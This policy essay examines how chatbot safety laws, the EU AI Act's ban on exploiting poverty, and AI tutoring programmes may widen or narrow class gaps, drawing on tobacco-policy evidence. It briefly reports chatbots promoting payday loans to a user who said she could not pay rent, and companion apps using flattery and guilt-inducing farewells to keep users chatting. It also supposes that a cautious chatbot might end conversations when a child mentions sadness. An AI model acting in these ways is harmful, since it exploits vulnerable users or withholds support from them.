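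Research outside tobacco partly supports this advice. *Caries Preventive Interventions and Oral Health Inequalities*, a review of tooth decay prevention, rates fluoridated water and supervised toothbrushing in nursery schools as likely to reduce inequalities. *What works to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in hospitalisations and readmissions?* warns that programmes relying on patients to manage their own care risk widening inequalities. But *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, which covers 29 reviews, found mixed results even for policies that act on whole populations. Food subsidies and vaccination reduced inequalities, while other policies made no difference or increased them.

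Taxes fit neither group neatly. A smoker can't avoid noticing a higher price, but she benefits only if she quits, which takes a lot of effort. The tax narrows the gap because it gives poorer smokers a stronger incentive to quit, though it doesn't make quitting easier for them.

A measure can also narrow a gap even when it works better for richer people, as long as poorer people have more of the problem. Suppose that 16% of poorer adults and 6% of richer ones smoke, close to the American figures, and a new treatment helps 5% of the poorer smokers and 10% of the richer ones to quit. Smoking falls to 15.2% and 5.4%, so the gap shrinks slightly, from 10 percentage points to 9.8, though the ratio rises from 2.7 to 2.8. Phelan and colleagues call the narrowing in percentage points "give back". It depends on when a remedy arrives, because in 1954, when rich and poor smoked at the same rate, the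 same treatment would have opened a gap.

### What these remedies cost poorer people

Among people who keep smoking, tobacco taxes take a larger share of income from the poor, which is the most common objection to these taxes. Agaku found that daily smokers smoke an average of 21 packs a month. An extra dollar a pack would cost such a smoker about $255 a year, which is 0.85% of a $30,000 income and 0.17% of a $150,000 income. Poorer adults are also much more likely to smoke.

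People who quit because of the tax save money. If a pack cost $8 before the rise, a daily smoker who stops saves about $2,000 a year. For poor smokers as a group to spend no more than before, about one in nine would have to quit, and price rises of this size usually reduce smoking by less than that. So a tobacco tax can narrow the gap in health while widening the gap in money. A government can spend the revenue on poor households or on free help with quitting, but the smokers who lose most won't necessarily benefit.

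How serious this is depends partly on whether smokers want to quit. A higher price may be a welcome push for someone who does, but it is a penalty for a poor person who enjoys smoking and accepts the risk. Because nicotine is addictive, it is difficult to tell these people apart by what they buy.

Bans and caps raise a similar problem because they remove choices that people value. A borrower who needs $200 to repair the car that gets her to work might be better off with an expensive loan than without a job. If the payday lender closes, she may pay a larger overdraft fee instead. Economists disagree about how often this happens and whether borrowers are better off overall without payday loans. The case for a cap is stronger when most of a lender's income comes from people who have to keep extending the same loan than when it comes from people who borrow once and repay on time.

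Some structural measures avoid this trade-off. Banning lead paint and requiring air bags took away nothing that people had much reason to miss. The £2 stake limit is somewhere in between, since people can still play the same game for less money, and it disappoints only those who wanted to bet more.

Some measures that depend on people's effort have reached the poor. Stop-smoking services did so when they recruited heavily among poorer smokers, much as the producers of *Sesame Street* sent staff into poor neighbourhoods to find viewers. Such services can cost more per person helped and reach fewer people than a tax does. But unlike a tax or a warning, they help people who already want to stop and can't manage it alone.

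## What present AI rules and programmes would do to the gap

Most laws on AI chatbots protect children or people who talk about suicide. Although hardly any mention income or education, these laws can still change the gap between classes. Some are structural and protect people without requiring them to do anything. Others are effort-dependent and protect only people who notice a warning or change a setting. Governments have also begun to provide AI tools and courses, which help only those who use them.

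### Companion laws

By July 2026, 12 US states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. An analyst quoted there considers California's and New York's laws the most comprehensive.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main protection | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | Crisis referral, reminders that the chatbot is an AI | All users |
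| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Crisis referral, plus break reminders for minors | All users, with extra rules for known minors |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026, most duties start in July 2027 | Time limits, no memory or notifications, limits on manipulative replies | Under-18s |
| New York's 2026 law | Signed in October 2026, starts in January 2027 | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features | Anyone who hasn't passed an age check |
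| GUARD Act (federal bill) | On the Senate calendar since May 2026 | Ban on AI companions, age checks for all users | Under-18s |

Article 47 requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. According to the Rockland County Business Journal, they must also remind users at the start of each session, and every three hours, that they are talking to an AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has a similar crisis rule.

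A crisis rule requires no effort from the user until the referral arrives. After that, a lawyer can book a therapist the next morning, while someone without insurance may get only one free call to a helpline. Reminders that a chatbot is an AI work only if the user makes an effort. Labels naming an AI as the author of a political message made no difference to persuasion at any level of education. A reminder might still help a confused user, but probably not one who already knows she is talking to a machine.

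Adam's Law goes much further. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The state Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

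The text published by CalMatters (2026) sets four defaults for users under 18. The chatbot doesn't carry memories between conversations, sends no push notifications, and stops after one hour in a session or two hours in a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

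These defaults could narrow a gap in supervision. If a mother works evenings and never hears of the law, the two-hour limit still applies to her son. Parents with more time can raise it for a child who needs the chatbot for a long school project.

Other parts of the law depend more on parents. When a company sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it can either notify the parent through a linked account or give the child direct access to a crisis line. Families that haven't linked accounts may therefore get no warning, and few families link them. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's. If richer parents link accounts more often, they will get more of the warnings.

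Two thresholds in the law could work against poorer families. Families can sue over a child's financial loss only if it exceeds $1,000. A loss of $900 is 3% of a $30,000 income and 0.6% of a $150,000 income, but neither family could sue. The law also requires independent safety audits from 2029, but exempts companies with revenue under $500 million until 2032. At Ark Invest's estimate of three cents of revenue per hour of use, a companion app would need about 46 million people chatting for an hour every day to reach that threshold. Until 2032, the audits will therefore mostly cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which teenagers from richer homes use more, and miss apps like Character.AI, which teenagers from poorer homes use more.

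New York's new law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars companies from offering 12 chatbot features until they have used an approved method to check that the user is an adult. The features include flattery, implying a personal relationship with the user, asking unprompted questions about her feelings, and using personal information she shared more than 12 hours earlier. The law covers general chatbots as well as companion apps, and the fine can reach $25,000 per violation.

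This law could protect some adults too, because anyone who never completes the age check keeps the restricted chatbot. Those adults may well be poorer on average, since poorer people trust AI less and are less likely to have a current driving licence. California's law has a similar effect, because a company can skip age checks if it gives every user the protections meant for children. Neither legislature seems to have intended this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of Adam's Law, mentions a "societal loneliness epidemic", but the law's special protections depend on age.

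The legal definition of a companion matters more for adults than for teenagers, because most adults who use AI companions use ChatGPT and few use Character.AI. A law limited to companion apps would not cover most of these adults. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get state rules to exempt some of their main products.

### Federal bills, regulators and company limits

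The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. K-12 Dive reports that all chatbot users would have to verify their age, and that companies could face criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offence for sexual content or encouragement of violence involving minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026.

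The House passed a separate package on children's online safety in June, but a rival Senate measure made its future uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four bills of its own, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". These proposals also sort people by age.

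In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry into AI companions by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders gather information but don't require changes to any product. The FTC doesn't appear to have published its findings. They would be most useful for understanding class differences if they showed which users the companies earn most from, which no survey can reveal.

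Some companies have set their own limits. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Teenagers from the poorest homes were about twice as likely as those from the richest to use the app, so the ban affected a larger share of them, whether the app had been harming or comforting them.

OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT require a parent to link accounts first, and they may not work reliably even then. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate.

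### The European ban on exploiting poverty

The European Union has the only major AI rule that mentions people's economic situation. Article 5(1)(b) of its AI Act bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- Its aim or its effect is to distort their behaviour materially.
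- The distortion causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can break the rule without meaning to, because the effect on behaviour is enough.

The European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind courts, interpret "social or economic situation" to include extreme poverty and temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt. One of their examples is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money with advertisements for predatory financial products. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can be lonely, though a separate ban on manipulative techniques may cover those who exploit it.

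If a chatbot promotes payday loans to a woman who has just said she can't pay her rent, as the models did in Maier and colleagues' tests, it is using her debts to sell to her, and those debts count as an economic situation. A regulator would still have to show that she took out a loan she would otherwise have refused, and that it harmed her significantly. One $15 fee probably wouldn't count as significant harm, but $480 in fees on a $400 loan might.

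The ban would not cover most of the costs described in earlier sections. A chatbot that steers savers towards a fund with higher fees costs them money without exploiting anyone's poverty. One that gives simpler explanations to students from poor families probably doesn't distort their behaviour. The widower who talks to a companion app every evening is covered only if the app exploits his age or his small pension, because loneliness doesn't count.

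The ban in Article 5(1)(b) would be a structural protection if regulators enforced it, because the woman with the rent arrears wouldn't need to know it exists. But national regulators have to find the cases, and poorer victims of fraud seem less likely to complain. No regulator appears to have published a decision under the article. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes Italy's €5 million fine on Replika, which came under data protection law and partly concerned age checks.

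### Tutors, subscriptions and courses

Rules limit harm, while access programmes try to spread the gains. In January 2026 the British government announced a plan to make AI tutoring tools available to schools by the end of 2027, for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year aged about 13 to 16. Giving a tutor only to disadvantaged pupils makes the gap much more likely to narrow.

In the Medly trial, disadvantaged pupils gained 0.28 standard deviations and the others gained 0.35. These gains give a rough idea of the difference, though they were not statistically distinguishable. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of disadvantaged pupils and 80% of the others use such a tutor when their school offers it.

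| | Average gain, disadvantaged pupils | Average gain, other pupils | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only disadvantaged pupils get the tutor | 0.17 | 0 | Narrows by 0.17 |
| All pupils get the tutor | 0.17 | 0.28 | Widens by 0.11 |

The government can't stop other parents from buying a tutor, so the real result would probably lie between the two rows. Pupils also have to use the tutor, not just have access to it, and a school that sets aside a supervised lesson for it would do more for a boy with nowhere quiet to study than one that only gives him a password.

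Estonia offers AI to all pupils in a year group. Its AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers, and vocational schools were due to join a year later. In many countries vocational pupils come from poorer families, so starting with academic schools may have briefly favoured pupils from richer families. Evaluators don't appear to have published results by family background for either the Estonian or the British programme.

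Universities have also bought subscriptions. California State University, which has many students from low-income families, agreed in 2025 to give ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. This would narrow the gap between its students and those who can pay for their own subscriptions, but it doesn't help people of the same age who didn't go to college.

AI literacy courses have a harder problem, because people have to sign up and finish. Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and a Finnish technology company, has had more than a million sign-ups since 2018, but that number doesn't show how many of those people had little schooling. Harvard and MIT's free courses drew participants from richer neighbourhoods, and an AI course probably will too unless it recruits elsewhere. Courses could also teach the wrong thing, since knowing how a language model works would help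 the woman with rent arrears less than knowing to mention the rent.

Libraries reach people who have no computer and wouldn't enrol in a course. In Philadelphia, however, new library computers helped middle-class children more than poorer children, largely because adults sat beside the middle-class children. A library that adds chatbot access without staff to help would probably also benefit middle-class users more. A librarian who helps a man check a chatbot's answer about his benefits gives him some of the knowledge he lacks, but she can help only a few people an hour.

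### A default limit and an optional setting

A government that wants to reduce retention tactics, such as guilt-inducing farewells and notifications meant to bring users back, could require every companion product to turn them off by default, for adults too, and let users turn them back on. Or it could require an optional wellbeing setting that users have to find and turn on.

The example below starts from Elon University's finding that 24% of adults with a high school education or less are companion users, compared with 29% of those with a four-year degree. All the switching rates are invented, and each column describes 1,000 internet-using adults.

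| | High school or less | Four-year degree |
|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 240 | 290 |
| Share who turn on the optional setting | 10% | 25% |
| Still exposed with the optional setting | 216 | 218 |
| Share who turn off the default limit | 10% | 10% |
| Still exposed with the default limit | 24 | 29 |

The optional setting protects 72 graduates but only 24 less educated people. It leaves 90% of less educated companion users exposed, compared with 75% of graduate users. However, the number still exposed per 1,000 adults is almost the same in both groups, because more graduates used companions to start with. The setting therefore widens the gap among companion users but not among adults as a whole.

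The default leaves far fewer people exposed in both groups, even if both groups take up the optional setting at the same rate. If only 2% of each group turned on the optional setting, about the share of American teenagers who had linked their Snapchat account to a parent's, 235 less educated people and 284 graduates would still be exposed.

Defaults can fail when companies profit from getting people to change them. Since 2010, US banks have needed a customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on most card payments, and they persuaded many of the customers who overdrew most often to agree. If companion apps persuaded 30% of less educated users and 10% of graduates to switch the tactics back on, 72 less educated people and 29 graduates would remain exposed. That would open a gap, though 72 is still a third of the number of less educated people exposed under the optional setting. A government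 could limit this by banning apps from repeatedly asking users to switch.

The benefit to each person is uncertain. Manipulative farewells kept newcomers chatting longer, but nobody has tested whether removing them makes people less lonely or dependent. Poorer users have fewer close relationships, so the default would help them most if isolated people suffer more from these tactics, but the evidence for that is limited.

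### Objections

Many people object that such rules treat everyone as incapable of deciding. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), from the digital rights group EFF, makes this objection to a federal bill. For adults, the objection is stronger against a ban than against a default, which they can change. But a default still has a downside if it removes a feature people like. New York's rule on old personal information would make a companion forget the widower's late wife until he passed an age check, and he might find that crueller than any farewell message. A limit on tactics that keep people from leaving takes away much less of what people like.

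Restrictions can also remove cheap support from people who have no other help. Poorer American children are more likely than richer ones to have discussed their feelings with AI, so a rule that limits these conversations would affect more of them, in both helpful and harmful ways. Adam's Law is meant to reduce the loss by letting chatbots give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But companies must also try to stop their chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, and a cautious company might end the conversation whenever a child mentions being sad. Children with no counsellor at school would lose most, so funding counsellors alongside the restrictions would make the rule much easier to defend.

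Age checks take some privacy from everyone, including adults. New York requires companies to delete the data from these checks afterwards and to offer at least one method that either doesn't need government identification or lets the user stay anonymous, which helps people without a current ID. California relies first on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. A child who borrows her mother's phone may therefore look like an adult, and children in poorer homes probably share phones more often. Users' conversations can also leak or be sold. According to Brinsa, Character.AI is in bankruptcy, and one bidder hopes to pay $10 million for assets that include records of what users told its characters.

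The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that age verification and blanket bans didn't work for social media, and recommends parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards instead (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). These measures would avoid most of the loss of privacy, but parental controls protect only children whose parents use them.

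Tobacco policy is also an imperfect guide. A tax on chatbots, unlike one on cigarettes, would take a cheap tutor and adviser from people who can't pay for human ones. Companion use among adults differs little by education, unlike smoking, and the average effects in trials so far are small. Chatbots also change every few months, so a rule that names specific features may soon be out of date. The £2 limit on betting machines is a closer parallel than a cigarette tax, because it kept the game but removed its most harmful feature.
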